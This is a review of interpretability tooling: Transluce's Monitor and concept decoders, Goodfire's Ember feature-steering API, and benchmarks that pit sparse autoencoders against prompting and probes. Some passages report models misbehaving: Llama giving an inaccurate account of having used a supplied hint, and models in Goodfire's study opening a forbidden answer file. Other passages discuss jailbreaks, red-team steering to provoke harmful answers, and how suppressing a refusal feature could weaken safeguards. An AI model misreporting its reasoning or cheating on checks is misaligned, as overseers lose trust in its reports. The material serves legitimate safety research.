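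Suppose neuron A has an activation of 8, and each unit of activation adds 0.01 to the token's score. Its attribution is 0.08. Neuron B has an activation of only 2, but each unit adds 0.3, so its attribution is 0.6. B therefore ranks below A by activation but above it by attribution. Attribution is an estimate that treats the effect of each unit as constant, so switching B off might lower the score by more or less than 0.6.

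Both lists are long, so an assistant called the AI linter shortens them by grouping related neurons. It also points out groups that seem out of place in the conversation, much as a linter in programming flags suspicious code. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how the grouping works. GPT-4o mini shortens each label, and a standard clustering method groups labels with similar meanings. GPT-4o mini then writes a title for each group and rates how similar its labels are, from 1 to 7.

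The whole procedure uses only the text of the labels, so it will group neurons with similar wrong labels and may separate neurons that do the same job because their labels use different words. As Dasdan and colleagues point out, no step tests a group's title against the neurons' activations. Choi and colleagues found that the linter sometimes failed to show informative groups.

Users can also steer the model by typing a description, such as "Bible verses". Monitor finds the neurons whose labels match and lets the user strengthen or suppress them together. The labels therefore affect which neurons change, whereas they play no part in the computation when a user moves Neuronpedia's slider. If a user suppresses the "Bible verses" neurons, Monitor will also suppress any that were mislabeled as Bible neurons and miss real Bible neurons with poor labels.

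### Why the model said 9.11 was bigger than 9.8

Transluce's main example is a well-known error. Asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama often chooses 9.11, although 9.8 is bigger because it equals 9.80. For this answer, Monitor showed groups of neurons related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In all of these, 11 comes after 8, as when 11 September follows 8 September or verse 11 follows verse 8. When Transluce suppressed these neurons, the model gave the right answer.

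*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Monitor team used a set of comparisons of the form X.Y and X.Z, not just one pair of numbers, and that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the model's errors.

Transluce changed the neurons' activity and the answer changed, which is better evidence than a list of active neurons because it shows that their activity helped produce the error. The popular explanation that the model mistakes decimals for dates or verses goes further, and it depends on the neurons' labels being accurate. A neuron that was strongest on Bible verses might respond to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark, including software versions, where 9.11 also comes after 9.8. Choi and colleagues mention that Monitor revealed "bible" neurons active on texts unrelated to the Bible, and they suggest superposition as a possible reason.

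Pairs such as 9.12 and 9.11, where date order and decimal order agree, are a useful check on the repair. If suppressing the neurons only pushed the model towards the number with the smaller second part, the model would start to get these pairs wrong. Suppressing an equal number of unrelated neurons is another useful check, because almost any disturbance can turn a wrong answer to a two-option question into a right one.

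*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) explains the same error in the same model without referring to dates or verses. The model was wrong every time with prompts in a question-and-answer format, 95 per cent of the time in its chat format, and never in a plainer format. Sandoval copied the output of the attention mechanism at layer 10 from the plainer format into the question-and-answer format, and the error disappeared. Copying in the other direction produced the error.

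That evidence is weaker than it looks. Sandoval reports 1,000 trials per format, but ran the model at temperature 0, where its output is almost the same each time, so repeating a trial adds little information. In the question-and-answer format, the model got only two of the five tested number pairs wrong, and the repair worked for one of them.

Still, the effect of the format is hard to explain by dates alone, because the digits are the same in every format. Both explanations could be right. Attention carries information between tokens, so what happens at layer 10 might determine whether date neurons in later layers become active. Measuring those neurons before and after Sandoval's repair could test this.

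A Monitor user reported a similar repair in a comment on the founders' letter. The user had spent some time trying to debug letter-counting errors with SAEs. Llama answered zero when asked how many rs are in "berry". Monitor showed groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. The model answered two after the user suppressed those neurons.

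The explanation is plausible and would be hard to guess from the answer alone. But the only evidence for it is one word and one user's account. Two is also a likely guess once the model stops answering zero, so words with one or three r's would make a better test.

### Who uses Monitor now

It is unclear whether Transluce still hosts Monitor's public demo, but the code is available. Transluce's *observatory* (2024) contains both Monitor and the labelling pipeline under a licence that lets anyone run and change them, although users need their own OpenAI and Anthropic accounts. Transluce's GitHub page lists 251 stars, which are roughly equivalent to bookmarks, and dates the last update to 16 March 2026.

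Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, a fundraising page, reports more than 12,000 downloads of the neuron labels but gives no usage figure for Monitor. It says that over 25 organisations have used Docent, another of the lab's tools. Docent analyses transcripts of AI agents' actions and doesn't need access to the agents' activations.

The most detailed independent use of Monitor is the study by Dasdan and colleagues, who ran 54 moral prompts through its neuron and group views. About 5 per cent of the neurons shown had labels related to ethics. In prompts about the trolley problem, where a person must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save five, the first of these neurons typically came third in the list, compared with ninth in the other prompts. Many prominent groups were about the setting of the prompt, such as the lever, rather than its moral content.

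Dasdan and colleagues state that they did not check individual labels or change any neurons. Their figures therefore describe how often ethics labels appear, which may differ from how often the model uses ethical considerations. For example, they note that a neuron that covers both competitive sports and strategic competition might be active on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about cooperation, regardless of the puzzle's moral content.

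Transluce has continued to work with neurons. In April 2026 it released *ADAG*, a program that traces how neurons affect one another as a model produces an answer, then automatically groups the neurons and describes each group. Like *circuit-tracer*, it works backwards from the model's most likely next tokens and drops the weakest contributors. It groups neurons by their attribution profiles, whereas Monitor groups them by the wording of their labels.

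Outside researchers have used this code. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* ran it on 100 prompts about capital cities and kept the top 150 neurons in each graph. But the researchers collected their own activating examples and had GPT-5 mini write new labels, with separate ones for positive and negative activations. In a comment on the fundraising page, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda credits Transluce with arguing that neurons work fine for this kind of tracing, without more elaborate units such as transcoders.

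### Predictive Concept Decoders

Transluce's next design replaced the hand-built assistant with a trained one. Huang and colleagues argue that tools like the linter are limited by the general-purpose models inside them, which nobody trained for interpretability. In December 2025 they published an alternative, the Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD), which answers users' questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. They reason that a system that understands a model's activations should be able to predict what the model does next, and that predictions are easy to check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* is on the programme of ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and they have also opened a public demo.

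A PCD has two parts. The encoder reads the activations at layer 15 of Llama and compares them with a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, of which it keeps the 16 strongest for each token:

a' = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

Here a is the activation. W_enc and b_enc work as they do in an SAE, and TopK sets all but the 16 largest results to zero. W_emb turns the remaining concepts into a list of numbers, a', which goes to the second part, the decoder. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small number of extra trainable weights.

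In the first stage of training, Huang and colleagues cut web texts into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two pieces, and the encoder turns its activations on the middle piece into concepts. The decoder predicts the third piece, one token at a time, from those concepts and the earlier tokens of the third piece. The concepts are its only source of information about the first two pieces. This stage needs no human labels, and the version used in the main tests trained on 72 million tokens.

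In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is employed. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it outputs have to be useful for many questions.

Huang and colleagues tested the PCD on things that Llama does without saying so. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. They put 50 harmful requests into three known jailbreaks and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. For the jailbreak that hides the request in a story about a dream, the decoder named the harmful action half the time. Every other method, including asking Llama directly, named it less than 30 per cent of the time.

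In another test, Llama had to find a large prime number, and the prompt supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to describe a clever method of its own. The PCD reported the hint far more often when Huang and colleagues removed the limit of 16 concepts and let the decoder read the full activation. LatentQA, an older type of decoder with no concept list, did almost as well as the PCD without the limit. More training improved the limited version. Removing the limit also more than tripled the PCD's success rate on the jailbreak in which three speakers tell the story.

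These results weaken the case for the design, because a person needs the short list of concepts to check the decoder's answer, and without the limit there is no such list. The concepts were also no better than those of a good SAE. When the researchers added a known concept to Llama's activations, the SAE found more features directly related to it, and Huang and colleagues accept that ordinary SAEs may still provide the best dictionary.

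The PCD also has machine-written labels, but they play a smaller role than in Monitor. Huang and colleagues labelled all 32,768 concepts with the 2024 pipeline, but the decoder uses the concepts' numerical representations, not their labels. A wrong label can change Monitor's groups, but it can't change the decoder's answer. It can still mislead a person who uses the labels to check that answer.

Huang and colleagues tried this kind of check on the decimal error. They asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, and about 30 per cent of its answers mentioned times and dates. Concepts with date-related labels were among the strongest in over 90 per cent of cases. This agrees with the Monitor result, though both sets of labels came from the same pipeline. The evidence would be more convincing if date concepts were less active when Llama compares the numbers correctly,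 since 9.11 looks like a date either way.

Their other example shows how much can depend on a single label. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. As supporting evidence, Huang and colleagues report that a concept whose label begins "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts" was among the strongest for 48 of 50 requests. The paper's sample request, "Give me instructions to build a bomb.", ends with a full stop, so the punctuation may have activated the concept. Checking which token it was active on would help settle this.

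## Goodfire's Ember: features as controls for developers

Ember was a paid service for software developers. People use Neuronpedia and Monitor to study models, while Goodfire expected Ember's customers to change models and build products on them. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, says Goodfire was founded in June 2024. Two of the founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, came from a recruitment start-up. The third, Tom McGrath, had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team.

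Ho set out the company's case in November 2024. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by rewriting its prompt or by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. Goodfire considers both indirect. Ho said that a developer who writes a prompt is trying to activate a set of features without seeing them, and that after the first few improvements each new wording tends to break something that worked before. Fine-tuning takes time and money, and the model may also learn accidental patterns in the examples. If a company's sample replies are all polite and short, for instance, the model may become brief as well as polite.

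Ember let developers change a model's features directly. Ho called this "zero data, no-code fine-tuning", though he accepted that it can't teach a model new facts and that developers would still write a prompt. He thought its main advantage was fine control, since a developer can set a conciseness feature to any strength instead of only choosing whether to ask for concise answers in the prompt. A company with ten kinds of customer could keep one prompt and adjust a few settings for each kind. It could also make an edit conditional, so that a customer service agent offers bigger discounts when the model detects anger.

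Ho compared this with ordinary software, which programmers can read, edit and debug. But programmers fixing a bug read the code itself, while Ember users read only a machine-written label. The control is precise only if each feature does one thing, and developers can inspect it only if the label is right. Ho supported his case with examples, leaving other researchers to compare steering with prompting directly.

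### What Goodfire released in December 2024

Goodfire first offered feature steering in September 2024, in a free preview with a chat interface for Llama 3 8B. Ember followed on 23 December as an API for two newer models, each with its own SAE. The technical figures below come from Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* and *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, and the prices come from Contrary Research.

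| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer the SAE reads | 19 | 50 |
| Average number of active features per token | 91 | 121 |
| Features removed before release, including dead ones | about 30% | about 3.5% |
| Price per million tokens | $0.35 | $1.90 |

Goodfire trained both SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. It had learned from the preview that features from SAEs trained on web text were interesting but worked less well in chat, as *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains. Goodfire suspected that many of the features that set the style of a reply are active on special tokens, such as the hidden markers between the user's turn and the model's, and web text doesn't contain these tokens.

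For the preview, Claude wrote the labels from examples across the whole range of each feature's activation strengths. Goodfire used broadly the same methods for the 70B model. To score a label, Goodfire had a language model read it and pick which of two samples activated the feature. In a harder test, the model chose among four examples, where the three wrong ones came from features with similar labels and guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Goodfire concluded that its labels could be used to tell even similar features apart.

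It also reported that many of the most influential features are active on special tokens or punctuation, and that Claude tended to label them as being about those tokens instead of the information the model stores there. These mislabeled features may include ones that set the style of a reply, so a developer who searched for "formal tone" might miss the one that matters most.

Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes three ways for developers to find features. Feature search matches a typed phrase to features by meaning. Contrastive search takes two sets of example conversations, one with the behaviour the developer wants and one without it, and finds the features that best separate them. According to Contrary Research, it can then re-rank those features using a written description of the behaviour. Auto Steer takes a short request and returns a set of features and their strengths. Goodfire's launch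 post doesn't explain how Auto Steer chooses these, so it is unclear whether a wrong label could cause a bad choice.

Developers could also write rules. In one example, the developer raises two joke features whenever the model talks like a pirate, and stops the reply if the pirate features go above 0.75. The inspect function took a conversation and listed the labels of the most active features, for the whole text or for a single token. Developers could export these activations as a table of numbers, and save a set of edits, called a variant, as a file to load later.

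The numbers on such controls are relative. In the preview, Goodfire scaled every edit by h_max, the feature's highest activation in the examples collected for labelling:

size of edit = s · h_max, with s between −1 and 1

If the highest activation was 12, a setting of 0.5 meant an edit of 6. Developers used negative settings to block a feature.

### One task, from search to edited output

Contrary Research describes one of Goodfire's example tasks, in which a developer wants a model that chats normally but doesn't give out details about famous people. The table lists the steps for that task, plus two optional steps from the quickstart, inspecting and saving.

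| Step | Does it trust a label? |
|---|---|
| 1. Create a variant of a Llama model | No |
| 2. Search for "celebrities" | Yes: a relevant feature with a poor label may not appear |
| 3. Pick "Celebrity names and fame-indicating context" and "Documentation of celebrity relationship status and history" | Yes: the label is the reason for the choice |
| 4. Set both features to negative values | No: the edit uses only the features' directions |
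| 5. Ask the edited model about Brad Pitt | No |
| 6. Inspect the answer to see which features were active | Yes: the developer reads a list of labels |
| 7. Save the variant | No |

The edited model described Brad Pitt as "a very interesting character" and "a human who designs and creates things", and left out his biography and his fame. This is roughly what one would expect from the two labels.

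Developers have a harder time telling whether an edit removed everything they intended. In the preview's SAE, Goodfire often found "echo" features, which are groups of features active on similar text. Raising one of them usually worked, but suppressing a behaviour often required suppressing more than one. A developer who relies on label search needs every echo to have a good label, so a poor label does more harm when removing a behaviour than when adding one.

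The vague answers about Brad Pitt might also mean that the edit had damaged the model's memory for facts in general. Goodfire saw this kind of damage when it asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6, the model got the galaxy's size wrong but most other facts right. At 1, many facts were wrong, and some figures had shrunk to everyday sizes in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong.

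Claude, which graded the answers for style and coherence, still gave that last answer a high score. Goodfire suggests also asking the grader to check facts, and says it doesn't know how steering makes answers less accurate. A developer could have predicted the new style from the pirate label, but not the factual errors. Asking the celebrity variant a few questions about galaxies or chemistry would show whether it had lost only its knowledge of famous people.

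Goodfire found that steering certain features reliably changed the model's behavior, while steering others that looked very similar had almost no effect. It suspects that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an SAE at one layer captures only part of them.

### Rules and classifiers

A conditional edit can depend on two labels, one for the trigger and one for the action. Goodfire's main safety demonstration was a model variant that raised the refusal feature whenever it detected a jailbreak pattern. Goodfire says that this drastically increased the model's resistance to jailbreaks without affecting performance, speed or cost. It describes a test on jailbreak prompts from the StrongREJECT dataset. Such prompts can be used to check that the rule catches attacks, but measuring how often it makes the model refuse harmless requests requires testing it on ordinary ones.

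In another example from Contrary Research's account, a program stops the model mid-reply when the feature labeled "References to the Coca-Cola brand" passes a threshold. The program then adds background on the brand and lets the model continue. If that feature actually responded to any soft drink, a question about Pepsi would also bring in the Coca-Cola background, and the developer might not find out until a customer asked such a question.

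Classifiers depend less on labels. Goodfire built a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no thresholds, that classified the sentiment of financial news with 75 per cent accuracy. It used three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". Once a developer has chosen the features, the tree uses only their activations, so it would be just as accurate if all three labels were wrong. The labels matter when somebody reads the tree to learn why it classified an article as positive.

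### The early users

In its launch post, Goodfire named three organisations that were already using Ember: the Japanese internet company Rakuten, the AI safety group Apollo Research, and Haize Labs, which looks for ways to make models misbehave. It also listed three uses, without linking them to particular organisations: improving results on safety benchmarks, finding scientific knowledge in specialised models, and studying how a model handles personal data.

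The work with Haize Labs is the best documented of the three. It began with the September preview, before Ember existed. According to Contrary Research, testers steer the model to provoke harmful answers, which helps them locate harmful and refusal-related features. They can then search for prompts that activate the harmful features. Because these are ordinary prompts, testers can also try them on closed models whose activations they can't see.

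Rakuten later worked with Goodfire on a detector for personal data. In the launch post, Goodfire thanks Apollo Research for its feedback but gives little other information about it.

Contrary Research writes that the three partners reported higher safety scores, faster checks for personal data and new scientific insights. This closely follows Goodfire's own list and adds no figures, so it is weak independent confirmation. Contrary Research also places the partnerships before 2024, although it says Goodfire didn't exist until June 2024.

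Contrary Research reports that more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's API at a hackathon in November 2024, on projects such as detecting attacks and removing hazardous behaviour. An early user of the preview, commenting on Goodfire's *[Linkpost] Play with SAEs on Llama 3*, praised the range of concepts and how clearly the features were labelled. This was a first impression, and it doesn't show whether the labels were accurate.

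### How Goodfire filtered harmful features

Developers could use a feature for graphic violence to make a model's output more violent. Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features it associated with dangerous content, explicit material or malicious behaviour. It also filtered users' inputs and the model's responses. Because the models were small, its main concern was graphic descriptions of crime, which the SAEs had learned from the chat data.

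Goodfire's removal rates of about 30 per cent and 3.5 per cent include dead features, which are never active, as well as harmful ones, so we can't tell from them how many features were harmful. The much higher rate for the smaller model could simply mean that its SAE had more dead features.

Goodfire says that for the preview it filtered out features and feature samples that violated its API's content categories. In its accounts of the filter, the company doesn't say whether it used the labels, the activating examples or both.

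If the filter used only labels, it would have kept a feature for bomb-making instructions with the label "numbered technical steps", and it might have removed a first-aid feature with the label "descriptions of severe injuries". A filter that used the activating examples would probably have removed the bomb-making feature.

Neither kind of filter would catch a feature that is active on harmless text but can have a harmful effect, such as the refusal feature. Goodfire kept that feature because the jailbreak defence needed it, but a user who turned it down instead of up might have made the model more willing to help with dangerous requests. Ember's input and output filters gave some protection against this, but a person who downloads the SAE and runs it privately doesn't have them.

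The gaps also affect research, because someone who finds few features about violence in the published SAEs can't conclude that Llama has few. Goodfire offered safety researchers access to the removed features on request.

### The withdrawal and the open SAEs

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to several of its older posts to say that its "SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated". It gave no reason. Goodfire had announced on 5 February that it had raised $150 million to design models with interpretability, but the timing doesn't establish that the funding or the new direction caused the withdrawal.

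It also doesn't show that the company had given up on labelled features. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview from the same month, Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell discussed using automatically labelled features to steer Kimi K2, a far larger model than either of Ember's. Goodfire had also come to use the name Ember for more than the API. In April 2025 it described Ember as a general platform for many kinds of model, and the following month it released Paint with Ember, which let users edit pictures by placing features on a grid. Goodfire's *Painting with Concepts* explains that the image model behind the tool divides each picture into 256 patches, which play the same role as tokens in text.

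The SAEs themselves are still available. Goodfire published both in January 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and its page for the smaller one was still online in August 2026. But on both SAEs' pages, Goodfire refers readers to the Ember software for the labels, so anyone who downloads an SAE has to find or write labels separately.

Neuronpedia had added the 70B SAE, with its own new labels, three months before the withdrawal, and it enabled steering on 22 November 2025. In July 2026, Neuronpedia's *Goodfire · Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* still offered browsing and both kinds of search. Developers who used Ember can find the same features there under different labels. If a paper quotes one of Goodfire's labels without the feature's number, the label may be hard to match to a feature on Neuronpedia.

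The new labels vary in quality. On Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled feature 45,033 "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", and the label has no score. Those are a fashion brand, the German for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French for trees. All four words have a "b" somewhere after the first letter, and Goodfire had reported a large cluster of features about letters and sounds in this SAE, so the feature may respond to spelling, in which case the label gives examples of the pattern without describing it. Feature 44,478 had no label on Neuronpedia in April 2026. For both features, the site collected activations on 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens, or 1.28 million tokens, about a quarter as much text as it used for the Gemma 2 dictionary described earlier.

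### What Goodfire offers now

Goodfire's current product is Silico, a platform for companies that train or fine-tune their own models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model, looks for faults such as reliance on accidental patterns in the data, and helps correct them. Customers must request access. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Balsam, gives a business price of $1,000 per user per month and mentions plans for discounts and grants for safety researchers. Companies can instead hire Goodfire's own engineers for a project, which can cost millions.

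In *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, Ho says Goodfire could now sell a platform like Silico because AI agents have become strong enough to do much of the interpretability work that its own staff used to do. Ember users chose features from a ready-made list for one of two Llama models, whereas a Silico customer brings a model and has an agent investigate it. Silico can still break a model down into features, which a person or an AI then has to interpret.

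Goodfire has also moved from editing finished models towards shaping them during training. On 5 November 2026 it published a method that uses probes for chosen concepts to reward a model for reaching an answer in the right way. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a test in which models solved maths puzzles with access to a file of answers they had been told not to open. Under ordinary training they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces such cheating, but so far it has tested this only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the largest systems. The researchers choose the concept before they train the probe, so they don't have to search for it through machine-written labels.

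On 17 November, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would place researchers inside the company. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to watch for unintended behaviour while OpenAI trains its models. It also cites a report that OpenAI had earlier discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire's managers saw more long-term value in staying independent and selling to several AI developers. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but plans to publish some of them.

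## The case that simpler tools do these jobs better

Goodfire presented Ember as an alternative to prompting and fine-tuning, so steering with labelled features should be tested against both. To detect when a concept comes up in a conversation, a developer can watch a feature or train a linear probe on examples with and without the concept. Sceptics argue that SAEs are worth training, labelling and hosting only if they beat these simpler methods, and in most published comparisons SAEs have done worse.

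### Steering against a prompt

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took their concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 features, with 500 concepts for each of four layers across two models. For each concept, they collected 72 texts that contained it, written by GPT-4o mini, and 72 that didn't. They trained the rival methods on these examples, which cost less than a cent per concept. The SAE needed no examples because it used the feature whose label had supplied the concept.

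Each method then had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, which went in front of the instruction. Another model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things, and the overall score was their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while any zero makes the whole score zero. This penalises steering so strong that it fills the answer with the concept and ruins the sentences. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

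| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with the example texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The detection score is the chance that a method rates a text with the concept above a text without it. Difference in means is one of the simplest methods. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction for detection and steering.

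Prompting beat the SAE on 94.5 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half a win. Its average score rose from about 0.71 in the model with 2 billion parameters to about 1.07 in the one with 9 billion, while the SAE's stayed at about 0.16. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect SAEs to catch up in bigger models. The linear probe, another simple method, steered worse than the SAE.

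A low score for the SAE could mean that the feature was useless or that its label was wrong. The detection scores suggest that labels were a large part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used the example texts instead of the label to pick the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a better detector than the feature with the matching label. They accept that poor labels explain some of the SAEs' weakness. But the better detectors were no better at steering the model, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, which suggests that the artificial texts made detection easy.

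The steering result counts most against Ember. Eric Ho had argued that developers get stuck rewriting prompts, but in AxBench a prompt that a language model wrote without revision won easily. AxBench doesn't test his narrower claims, such as setting a trait to an intermediate strength or keeping one prompt for ten kinds of customer. It also tests only adding a concept, while Ember's celebrity example and Monitor's main repairs suppress one.

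### Detection against a linear probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection on 113 yes-or-no datasets, including one on recognising front-page headlines. An ordinary linear probe reads every number in an activation, which here came from Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probe read only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They hoped that using a few meaningful features would make the probe less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data. This should help most in hard conditions, so they tried small training sets, uneven numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, wrong answers in the training data, and test texts unlike those used in training.

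The researchers tested whether SAE probes would improve a practitioner's existing toolkit. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this first with five standard methods, then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also brought no meaningful gain with small training sets or imbalanced classes. Because validation data can mislead in the other two conditions, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression there, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

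In one of the failures, a feature for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing it almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. On sentences translated into French it scored 0.64, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A developer couldn't tell this from a label such as "mentions of living rooms".

Kantamneni and colleagues also explain how an earlier study could have found SAE probes slightly ahead of standard methods. When both used only the last token of a text, SAE probes did better on 2.2 per cent of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when only the SAE probes could use every token, and fell to 8.7 per cent when the standard methods could too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the final results as "substantially more negative" than those in the team's earlier post.

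In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a test closer to safety work, which was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B even when a jailbreak disguised it. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks such as role-play or strings of odd characters. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. Both sets also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as a dangerous question the model only had to put into capital letters.

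Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, instead of the activation itself, also did significantly worse. So the SAE had lost some of the information before anyone chose a feature or read a label.

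Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They made fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several. They said their own probing results alone would not have changed their priorities, and that negative results from other groups, including the two above, contributed to the decision. The evidence is a little less independent than this suggests, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind tests and the study of 113 datasets.

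Both sets of results are relevant to Ember's conditional rules, such as the jailbreak defence triggered by a feature pattern. The DeepMind result suggests that a linear probe would have made a better trigger, though it doesn't show that Goodfire's rule failed, because Goodfire used a different model and an SAE trained on chat data. A developer could still have used a probe to detect an attack and then steered with the refusal feature.

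### Trained dictionaries against random ones

If SAE features are the model's own concepts, an SAE should do much better than a dictionary of random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three SAEs and deliberately limited what each could learn. The first had fixed random decoder directions, so training could not change the directions used for steering. In the second, training could change each decoder direction, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at or above 0.8. The third had a random encoder, which largely fixed in advance when each feature would be active.

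On the usual tests, the handicapped SAEs scored close to normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well machine-written labels predicted activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a single fact without disturbing others.

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the SAE that did best on editing could still move its decoder directions a lot. Two random directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, so a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach about 0.6 with a concept it has learned. The encoder could also learn when each feature should be active. With fixed decoder directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had label scores above 0.7.

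Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Their criticism implies that a high score beside a label on Neuronpedia is weak evidence that the model uses the concept, but it leaves largely open whether steering or searching with that feature works for a particular task.

### Choosing features by what they do

Defenders of SAEs reply that AxBench steered with badly chosen features, because labels describe what a feature responds to and not what it makes the model write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore chose features by their effect on the output. They turned a feature up strongly while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and looked at the 20 tokens that the feature's direction should promote. The score depends on whichever of these the model then ranked highest:

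output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

One feature scored 0.81 because turning it up made the model very likely to write a word such as "hair". The test takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled data. Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, with these results:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as first reported on AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
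| SAE, repeated with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original AxBench figures. But their own run with all features already scored higher than AxBench's. Compared with that run, choosing features by output score raised the result by 86 per cent at layer 20 and by only 21 per cent at layer 31. The rest of the improvement came from other differences between the two set-ups.

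The averages also cover only the features that passed. In a separate test, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 discarded about 60 per cent of features. A developer who needs a particular concept might find that its feature was discarded, but can ask for any concept in a prompt.

Later work supports choosing features by their effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off single features in four combinations of model and SAE and checked whether the correct answer became more or less likely. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change, got the direction right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Predictions based on how the features' activity varied with the answer were right in 17 to 35 per cent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds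 that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour often aren't the best for steering it. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, use the SAE's weights alone to partly predict which features will be hard to steer.

In the most direct revision of AxBench, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) replaced machine-written labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched a feature to a tag such as "baseball" if the feature was active mainly on posts with that tag, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each. On several of the 11 forums they used, the SAE did about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

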